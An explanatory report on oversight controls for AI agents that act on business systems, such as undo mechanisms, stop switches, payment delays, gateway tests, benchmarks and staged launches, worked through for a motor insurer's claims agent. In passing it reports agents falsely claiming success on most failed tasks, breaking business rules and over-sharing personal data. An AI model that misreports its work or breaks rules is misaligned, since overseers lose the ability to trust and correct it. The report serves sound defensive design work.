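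Atomix, by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), has programmers label each action in advance as reversible or irreversible. It carries out reversible actions immediately and holds irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, until the rest of the task is ready. The researchers tested it on simulated customer service tasks for a shop, where each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving errors behind, while most alternatives, including an ordinary saga, managed 0% to 7%. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the task did about as well, at 16 of 30 (53%), but this method can't recall emails that have already been sent. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should have. These results depend on correct labels, since an email mislabelled as reversible would go out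 immediately.

### Does undo make agents more reliable?

GoEX (Patil et al., April 2024) was an early attempt to give language model agents a general way to undo their actions. The researchers argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than the proposal, so an agent could act first if someone could reverse the action afterwards. Either a model writes a command to reverse the action and GoEX tries it on a small test copy, or the database keeps the earlier state. The second method is more reliable, but it takes more computing resources and may make other users wait. The paper presents a design and gives no success rates.

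Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit a year later in *STRATUS*. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Before each attempt, it records the cloud system's state and a severity score based on alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. One agent then carries out up to 20 commands. If the score worsens, another agent undoes the commands in reverse order. STRATUS also refuses actions it can't undo, or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

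| Method, using GPT-4o | Problems solved out of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Further attempts, without undoing the failed ones | 3 |
| Further attempts, each after an undo | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from undoing a failed repair before trying again, because failed repairs tended to leave the system harder to fix. But the test covered only 13 problems and used an old model. The guarantee that STRATUS never leaves a system worse than it found it also assumes that undo works perfectly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. Cloud platforms suit this approach because they can often return to a recorded configuration. An insurer can't return a garage's bank account to an earlier state, so it has less room for trial and error.

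Later systems have extended the idea. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its surroundings, while keeping a memory of what failed. Otherwise, an agent that still has a cancelled payment in its context may continue as if the garage had been paid. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, built a data analysis agent that keeps only the steps that pass its checks, and reported a 10.6% improvement in analysis quality over leading agents. This result doesn't show that the method can recover from a wrong payment.

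By late 2026, several operators were using agents to diagnose or repair cloud systems in production, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), but all the production reports came from the companies that had built the agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of undo in only 27 of 435 works on agents that keep memory over long periods, and reversal of outside effects such as payments was even rarer.

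### Stopping the agent

The insurer needs more than one way to stop its agent, because switching everything off for a small fault would delay 1,000 payments a day.

| Type of stop | Suitable case | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one copy of the agent | One copy keeps requesting payments that the gateway refuses | The other 39 copies |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Someone may have stolen them | Other agents, and any payment the bank has already accepted |
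| Block a tool for all agents | Several agents are making wrong payments | Reading files, adding notes and correcting addresses |
| Switch to manual work | Nobody knows the cause, or the model is unavailable | Only what staff can handle |

Revoking credentials may not stop an agent immediately. The agent's access tokens last ten minutes, and each allows one payment. If the gateway checks only the expiry time, 40 copies of the agent could still make up to 40 payments after someone presses the stop button. The gateway therefore needs to check a list of revoked credentials before every action.

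Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also leave records that disagree. Suppose the stop takes effect after the bank has paid a garage but before the agent has changed the claim from "approved" to "paid". An employee who takes over sees the claim still marked "approved" and may pay the garage again.

Agents are poor at repairing this kind of damage. Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-step tasks midway, including a database update and a software release. Simple retries and request keys each failed in every one of the more than 300 trials that counted. Checking the current state before retrying worked in 26% of trials, all from one of the four tasks. In the other three, the agent either couldn't see what the interruption had left behind or had no permitted way to fix it.

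The insurer can limit the problem by having two kinds of stop. In an ordinary stop, each copy finishes its current claim and takes no more. In an emergency stop, the gateway blocks everything at once. An ordinary stop is enough if the agent is writing unclear notes, but if money is going to a fraudster, an emergency stop is justified even though it may leave staff up to 40 unfinished tasks to sort out. The gateway should record each task before it begins, so that staff can list the unfinished ones and compare them with the bank's records before anyone resumes work.

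Anyone who reviews payments or investigates fraud should be able to pause the agent without a manager's permission. An unnecessary one-hour pause delays about 125 payments, while waiting an hour to pause the agent during a serious fault could let £44,000 of small payments go out. Restarting the agent requires more caution, so the head of claims could decide jointly with someone outside the team that built it, as the builders may be too confident in their own repair.

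Manual work can replace only a small part of what the agent does. If paying a claim by hand takes as long as a review, the insurer's four reviewers can make only 144 of the usual 1,000 payments a day. The insurer should therefore decide beforehand whom to pay first, such as policyholders who need a car for work. The backlog can also last much longer than the stop. If staff made none of the small payments by hand, a one-day stop would delay £352,000 of payments. The hourly cap lets the agent pay only £6,000 an hour on top of its usual payments, so clearing the backlog would take more than seven working days unless someone raised the cap.

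*The CASE Framework* recommends drills in which staff deliberately introduce faults to check that safeguards work in practice. The insurer could use fake claims that pay into an account of its own, and measure:

- the time from the first wrong payment to the alarm
- the time from the alarm to a decision to stop
- the time from that decision to the last payment
- the number of unfinished tasks, and how long staff take to resolve them
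- the number of urgent payments staff make by hand
- the time until the agent can safely restart.

The first three times add up to the period in which the agent can lose money. The insurer's hourly cap limits the loss to £100,000 only if that period is no longer than two hours. If a drill shows that it lasts three hours, the real limit is £150,000. Some drills should be held without warning and at awkward times, because a team that has gathered in advance will respond faster than it would in a real incident.

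### Payments that arrive in seconds

Stopping the agent doesn't bring back money that has already left the account. In the UK, a transfer through the Faster Payments system usually arrives within seconds. If the transfer was a mistake, the insurer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the return generally needs the recipient's agreement, and a fraudster may already have moved the money. The older Bacs system takes three working days, which leaves some time to withdraw an instruction.

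With instant payments, the control has to work before the money leaves. Large payments already wait for approval, as Sure recommends in *CAGE-1* (2026). For smaller sums, a short delay can give much of the same protection. Suppose the gateway holds each small payment for two hours. If a fault affects every payment and staff notice it after 90 minutes, they can cancel all the affected payments, worth about £66,000, before any money leaves. Without the delay, the insurer would have to ask more than 160 recipients to return the money.

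The delay is useful only if someone checks the queue. Software can look for duplicate bills and unusual totals for a garage, while reviewers examine a sample. Banks can also check whether the payee's name matches the account, a service known in the UK as Confirmation of Payee. This may catch a mistyped account number, but not an overpayment to the right garage.

The length of the delay can depend on how likely the insurer is to recover the money. A garage that sends bills every day can repay a mistaken payment through its next bill, so a two-hour delay may be enough. A first payment to a new account could wait until the next day. But a family stranded at night after a crash may need £150 for a hotel immediately. The insurer could let the agent make such payments without delay, up to a small daily total, and accept that it won't get some of the money back.

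## How are the controls tested, and what do real deployments show?

The motor insurer can practise stopping its claims agent, but it also has to decide when the agent is ready to start work. The agent may break the insurer's rules, and the tool gateway may fail to stop it. These faults need separate tests, because a trial in which the agent makes no forbidden request does not show whether the gateway would have refused one.

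### Testing the agent and testing the controls

Sure builds *CAGE-1* around this difference. A finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment correctly, but the company must also prove that the money can't be sent until someone with enough authority approves it.

The insurer can test the agent by giving it invented claims in a copy of the claims system. One claim might include an unapproved bill and a demand from the policyholder for payment that day. The agent passes if it requests no payment and explains that an employee has to approve the bill first.

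Testers need to check the agent's requests and the final records, because the agent's own report is unreliable. Zapier, which sells workflow automation, cites an analysis of earlier models in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. In that analysis, Opus wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

A log of each step also helps explain failures. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, and the agent often included personal details the application didn't need. IMDA reports that the agent's recorded reasoning sometimes included the assumption that it had to use everything it had been given.

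The insurer can test the controls without the model. A short script sends requests directly to the gateway, as a faulty or hijacked agent might.

| Request in the test system | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Pay an approved bill of £999.99 | Pay |
| Pay the same bill again | Refuse |
| Pay a bill that nobody has approved | Refuse |
| Pay an approved bill with a token for another claim | Refuse |
| Pay an approved bill of £1,000 | Hold for a reviewer |
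| Pay £400 after the hour's total has reached £50,000 | Hold for a reviewer |
| Write directly to the payments table with the agent's login | The database refuses |

The first request matters because a gateway that refused everything would pass most of the other tests. Sure also recommends repeating a request after circumstances change. For example, the gateway should pay the £1,000 bill once a reviewer approves it, but hold it again if the bill then changes to £1,100.

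Controls on data access also need testing. Knovel, a Singapore consultancy, tested an agent at the property company City Developments by logging in to seven accounts with different access rights. According to IMDA, the testers asked indirect questions about data that an account wasn't allowed to access, such as a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

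The gateway is ordinary software, so the insurer can run several hundred of these checks every night at little cost. But they cover only the attacks and mistakes the testers thought of.

### How well do current models follow business rules?

Developers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) is the closest to the insurer's work. Researchers at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, published it on 2 December. It gives agents 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including payments, travel and customer support. Another model plays the customer, and the agent works on invented records that are reset before each task.

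Each task has its own list of checks, and the agent has to pass all of them. They can cover the agent's actions, their order and details, what it told the customer, and which records should have changed or stayed the same. In one trial, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The reply, the actions and their order all passed, but the agent failed the task because the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

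Sixteen systems scored between 64.3% and 83.6%, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average score of 56.4%. The researchers ran the models at a low reasoning setting and did not include the newest ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, so these figures probably understate what the best agents can now do.

On 165 of the tasks, the list also contained a prohibition, such as a tool the agent must not call or a record it must leave alone. The agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of these trials but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. An agent can obey a prohibition by doing nothing, so a test that counts only violations would favour agents that get little done. The 8.8% violation rate overstates the harm because the researchers count a forbidden request even if the tool refused it.

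*AutomationBench-AA*, a leaderboard from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes more recent models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads, completing 79.3% of objectives without breaking a business rule, or 94% if rule-breaking is ignored. Gemma 3 27B, a small model from 2025, is among the models with the fewest violations, most likely because it attempts so little.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a benchmark of 657 tasks from Zapier that imitate work across 40 business applications. Software compares the final state of those applications with nearly 12,000 expected results. When the leaderboard opened in July, the best score was 48.6% and every model broke some rules. Agents completed about a third of the objectives in finance, the hardest area, and about 60% in support and operations.

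Scores are lower on other benchmarks, either because progress has been slower or because the tasks are harder. Claude Fable 5 leads Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, which grades the final state of company databases, with 51.1%, and GPT-6.2 Astra is not in the top three. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. In that benchmark, an agent must find the right policy in a large collection of documents before it acts on a bank customer's account. In March 2026, Malay, Nayak and colleagues found in *EnterpriseOps-Gym* that the best model correctly refused impossible tasks only 53.9% of the time.

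An average pass rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent handles the same task. Over three runs of CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 85.5% of tasks on average, but only 78.2% in all three runs. If its failures had fallen at random, it would have passed about 63% of tasks every time (0.855³), so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. The insurer could look for the kinds of claim its agent repeatedly gets wrong and leave those to staff.

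Adding a control can make an agent more consistent without making it more capable. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, an older model, passed 64.0% of a set of customer service tasks on one run and 46.0% on all four runs. With ToolGuard, a rule checker outside the model, it passed 57.5% on one run and 52.0% on all four. *PolicyGuard* (2026) attributes the gain in consistency to ToolGuard blocking the same tasks each time. A company might accept the lower single-run pass rate for payments, where a predictable refusal does less harm than an occasional wrong transfer.

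### From a benchmark score to 1,000 payments a day

At its average score, Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail about 145 of 1,000 benchmark tasks. Most of the insurer's payments should be easier than the benchmark tasks, because researchers choose tasks that expose weaknesses. But even an agent that rarely fails makes many mistakes at this volume.

| Payments handled correctly | Wrong payments per day | Per month of 22 working days | Chance of a day with none |
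|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 220 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | About 2 | 90% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. To make fewer than one mistake a month, the agent would need a success rate above 99.995%, which a benchmark of several hundred tasks can't measure. Benchmarks can help the insurer choose a model and anticipate its weaknesses, but the insurer has to measure the error rate on its own claims.

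### A staged launch

IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, starting with experienced users, trusted tools or systems where mistakes matter less. The insurer could use four stages and set a standard for each beforehand.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Work through 3,000 closed claims in a copy of the system | New kinds of claim, and customers' answers to new questions |
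| Beside staff | Read live claims and propose actions, without write access | Lost connections, duplicate payments and other faults in writing |
| Low-value writes | Add notes and make up to 50 payments a day of £100 or less | Errors in larger or more complex claims |
| Wider permission | Make payments below £1,000 within the hourly cap | Rare errors and determined attackers |

In the replay stage, the insurer has to restore each file to its state before the decision so that the agent can't read the answer. The old decisions may also be wrong, so a handler should review every disagreement instead of counting it as the agent's error.

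When the agent works beside staff, they should decide before seeing its proposal, because automation bias could make them agree with it. Suppose they disagree with the agent on 30 of 1,000 claims, and a senior handler finds that the agent was wrong on 10 and the staff on 20. The agent did better, but its true error rate may be higher than 1%, because this comparison can't reveal mistakes that both made.

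The third stage limits the direct loss to £5,000 a day and is the first to test the agent making changes to real records. It should include some difficult claims with small payments, because success with windscreen chips alone would be little evidence that the agent can handle collisions.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, launched coding agents in a similar way. In October 2025 it gave two of them to its own employees for use on less critical systems only, and did not let the agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. During that phase, it built central logging and a way to approve those connections. It has now begun giving the agents to developers at other agencies, and contractors are to follow. IMDA's account describes technical problems that the first phase helped solve, but gives no error rates.

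### What a clean trial shows

Suppose the insurer tests the agent on 3,000 claims to estimate how often it requests a payment that the rules forbid, and finds no such request. The true rate could still be above zero, because the result may be due to chance.

If the agent makes a forbidden request with probability p on each claim, the chance of n clean claims in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean claims is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is even lower. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

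The upper limit p on the rate after n clean claims comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean claims support a rate below 1%, 3,000 a rate below 0.1%, and 30,000 a rate below 0.01%. At 1,000 payments a day, even a rate just under 0.1% means almost one forbidden request a day for the gateway to stop.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

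- Each claim is an independent test. If the 3,000 claims come from 100 garages, and errors depend on each garage's invoice form, the trial is closer to 100 tests and the upper bound is about 3%.
- Future claims resemble the trial. Fraudsters look for weaknesses, so a clean trial on honest claims says little about attacks.
- Somebody would have noticed every error. The gateway can record every forbidden request, but reviewers catch only about 60% of wrong payments. The insurer would then need 5,000 reviewed payments with no error found to support a rate below 0.1%. Four reviewers would take about seven weeks to check them.
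- The insurer fixes the length of the trial beforehand and doesn't start again after a failure. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten trials.

An insurer that requires zero errors can also reject a good agent. If the agent's true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, it has only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 claims without an error. The insurer could instead plan a longer trial that allows one error. With one error in n claims, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so the trial would need roughly 4,700 claims to keep that bound at the permitted 0.1%.

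The 3/n rule is for rare errors that would be serious if a control failed. It doesn't suit the agent's ordinary payment mistakes, which are common enough for the insurer to estimate their rate directly.

### Why changes reopen the test

The trial covered only one combination of model, instructions and tools. If the insurer changes any of them, it can no longer be sure that the result of 3,000 clean claims applies to the agent it is running.

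A new model with the same overall score may fail at different tasks. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 451 of the 555 tasks, but on the 73 payment tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 failed nine and the other two failed three each. These are small numbers from a single run, but a company that relied on the overall score when switching from either GPT model to Claude Sonnet 5 could have unexpectedly tripled its payment failures.

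IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. That saves work, but the person who rewords a prompt may not be able to tell whether the change is minor. It would be safer to run the same few hundred test claims after every change and use the results to decide how much more testing is needed. The insurer can add each real mistake to the set so that an old fault doesn't return unnoticed.

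Adding a tool also requires new tests of the gateway, including tests of the new tool combined with existing ones. After a change of model, the agent should probably work alongside staff again for a while before it regains write access. The insurer also needs a fixed version of the model, or notice of updates, so it knows when to test again.

### What companies have reported

Accounts of agents at work in regulated firms are much less rigorous than the benchmarks. One of the more detailed accounts, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, October 2026), describes agents that changed Zafin's own software. All six authors work at Zafin, a financial technology company in Toronto, and the system they assess, AIOS, is its product.

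The sample was 49 real requests for new features. Agents worked with limited permissions and logged their actions, and people could review the request, the plan and the result. Agents could pause to ask about requests they found ambiguous.

| | Pricing software | Software for negotiating deals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Average effort saved, as estimated | 38% | 76% | 53% |
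| Average number of human interventions per request | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Average number of rounds of work per request | 6.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |

Zafin's developers estimated how much effort the agents had saved, and their team leader checked the estimates, but nobody built the same features without AIOS for comparison. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still be poor at judging how long the work would have taken without AI.

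Daya and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that AIOS caused the savings, and that they did not measure quality. They conclude that the controls remained intact, but they don't report any attempt to break the controls or how often the controls stopped a bad action. The study is reasonable evidence that agents can do useful work under fairly strict controls. It provides little evidence about customer records or payments, where a mistaken change takes effect before anyone can test it.

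Singapore's framework contains shorter accounts that companies submitted to IMDA. The most informative ones show how differently companies limit their agents.

| Company | What the agents do | Main limit | Results given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCBC, a bank | Draft memos on the source of a private banking customer's wealth | They make no decisions, and staff check and approve the memos | No figures |
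| MSD, a drug maker | Help prepare trial protocols and review clinical documents | Controls depend on five levels of agency | No figures |
| Dayos, a software company | Handle its own IT requests | They resolve the safest 60%, need approval for 30% and may not touch 10% | $121,000 a year saved in licence fees |
| Terminal 3, a data privacy company | Run its monthly payroll | A signed limit on each month's total, enforced by secure hardware | No figures |

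OCBC avoids most of the risks of write access by keeping the decision with its staff. MSD says it is still building the software that will enforce its rules while agents run, and won't allow the highest levels of autonomy until that is in place. By default, it also restricts each outside vendor's agents to that vendor's own products, because nobody has thoroughly tested what these agents do across several systems.

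Terminal 3's payroll agent is closest to the insurer's. Before each run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that lists the records the agent may use and the maximum total it may pay. The agent never receives salaries or account numbers, and the hardware blocks and records any request outside the limits. Terminal 3 doesn't say how many requests it has blocked, which would be very useful to know. The company sells privacy technology, so its account is also an advertisement for its approach.

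None of these companies reports a comparison group or an error rate. IMDA asked for examples of responsible use, so companies were unlikely to submit failures. The American lender with identity-checking agents could at least compare its speed with its earlier process. Many firms may have little to publish, since only around half of those in the UK survey reported ongoing monitoring.

### Do controls work better when they come first?

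The reason to design controls at the start is that some decisions are hard to change later. Suppose the insurer launches its agent with one tool that can run any database query. A year later, the agent depends on hundreds of kinds of query that nobody has listed. Programmers who want to replace the tool with narrower ones have to find out what each query was for and retest the whole agent. Missing log entries are a worse problem, because nobody can recreate them.

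Other teams also come to rely on the agent's permissions. The fraud team might build a daily report that uses the agent's broad login, and withdrawing that access would then break the report. Each new use of the access gives managers another reason to postpone withdrawing it.

However, a company that sets rules before launch has to guess what will go wrong. The insurer might require approval for every address correction, then find that the main problem is wrongly closed claims. It might also pay for a gateway and a credential service, then abandon the agent after a disappointing pilot. Strict limits can also slow learning, because a company that denies an agent write access can't see what errors it would make when changing records.

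GovTech's experience supports some of these objections. Staff found the original controls too burdensome, which would have been hard to judge beforehand. After the first phase, GovTech let developers run agents in a restricted environment so that the agents needed fewer approvals. It also replaced the setup for connecting tools with a simpler one.

Controls added later can also work. Railway made its deletion route safer after the PocketOS incident by adding a delay, without redesigning any agents. The ToolGuard results show that an outside checker can make an existing agent more consistent, though the agent completes somewhat less work. Both controls are outside the model, which probably matters more than when they were added.

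There is little direct evidence on whether controls work better when they are built in from the start or added later. IMDA prefers limits that are part of the design, but it doesn't compare them with limits added afterwards. Zafin ran all 49 requests under the same kind of controls, so its results can't show the difference either. Incident reports are biased because people seldom report controls that work. A fair test would give two teams the same agent and claims, have one build the controls before launch and the other add them afterwards, and compare losses, delays and total cost.

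Until someone runs such a test, it is sensible to build first the controls that would be hardest to change later. These include separate logins, narrow tools and complete records, as the American lender learned when its logs lacked case numbers. The £1,000 payment limit is only a number in the gateway's settings, so the insurer can start with a cautious figure and change it when it has better data.
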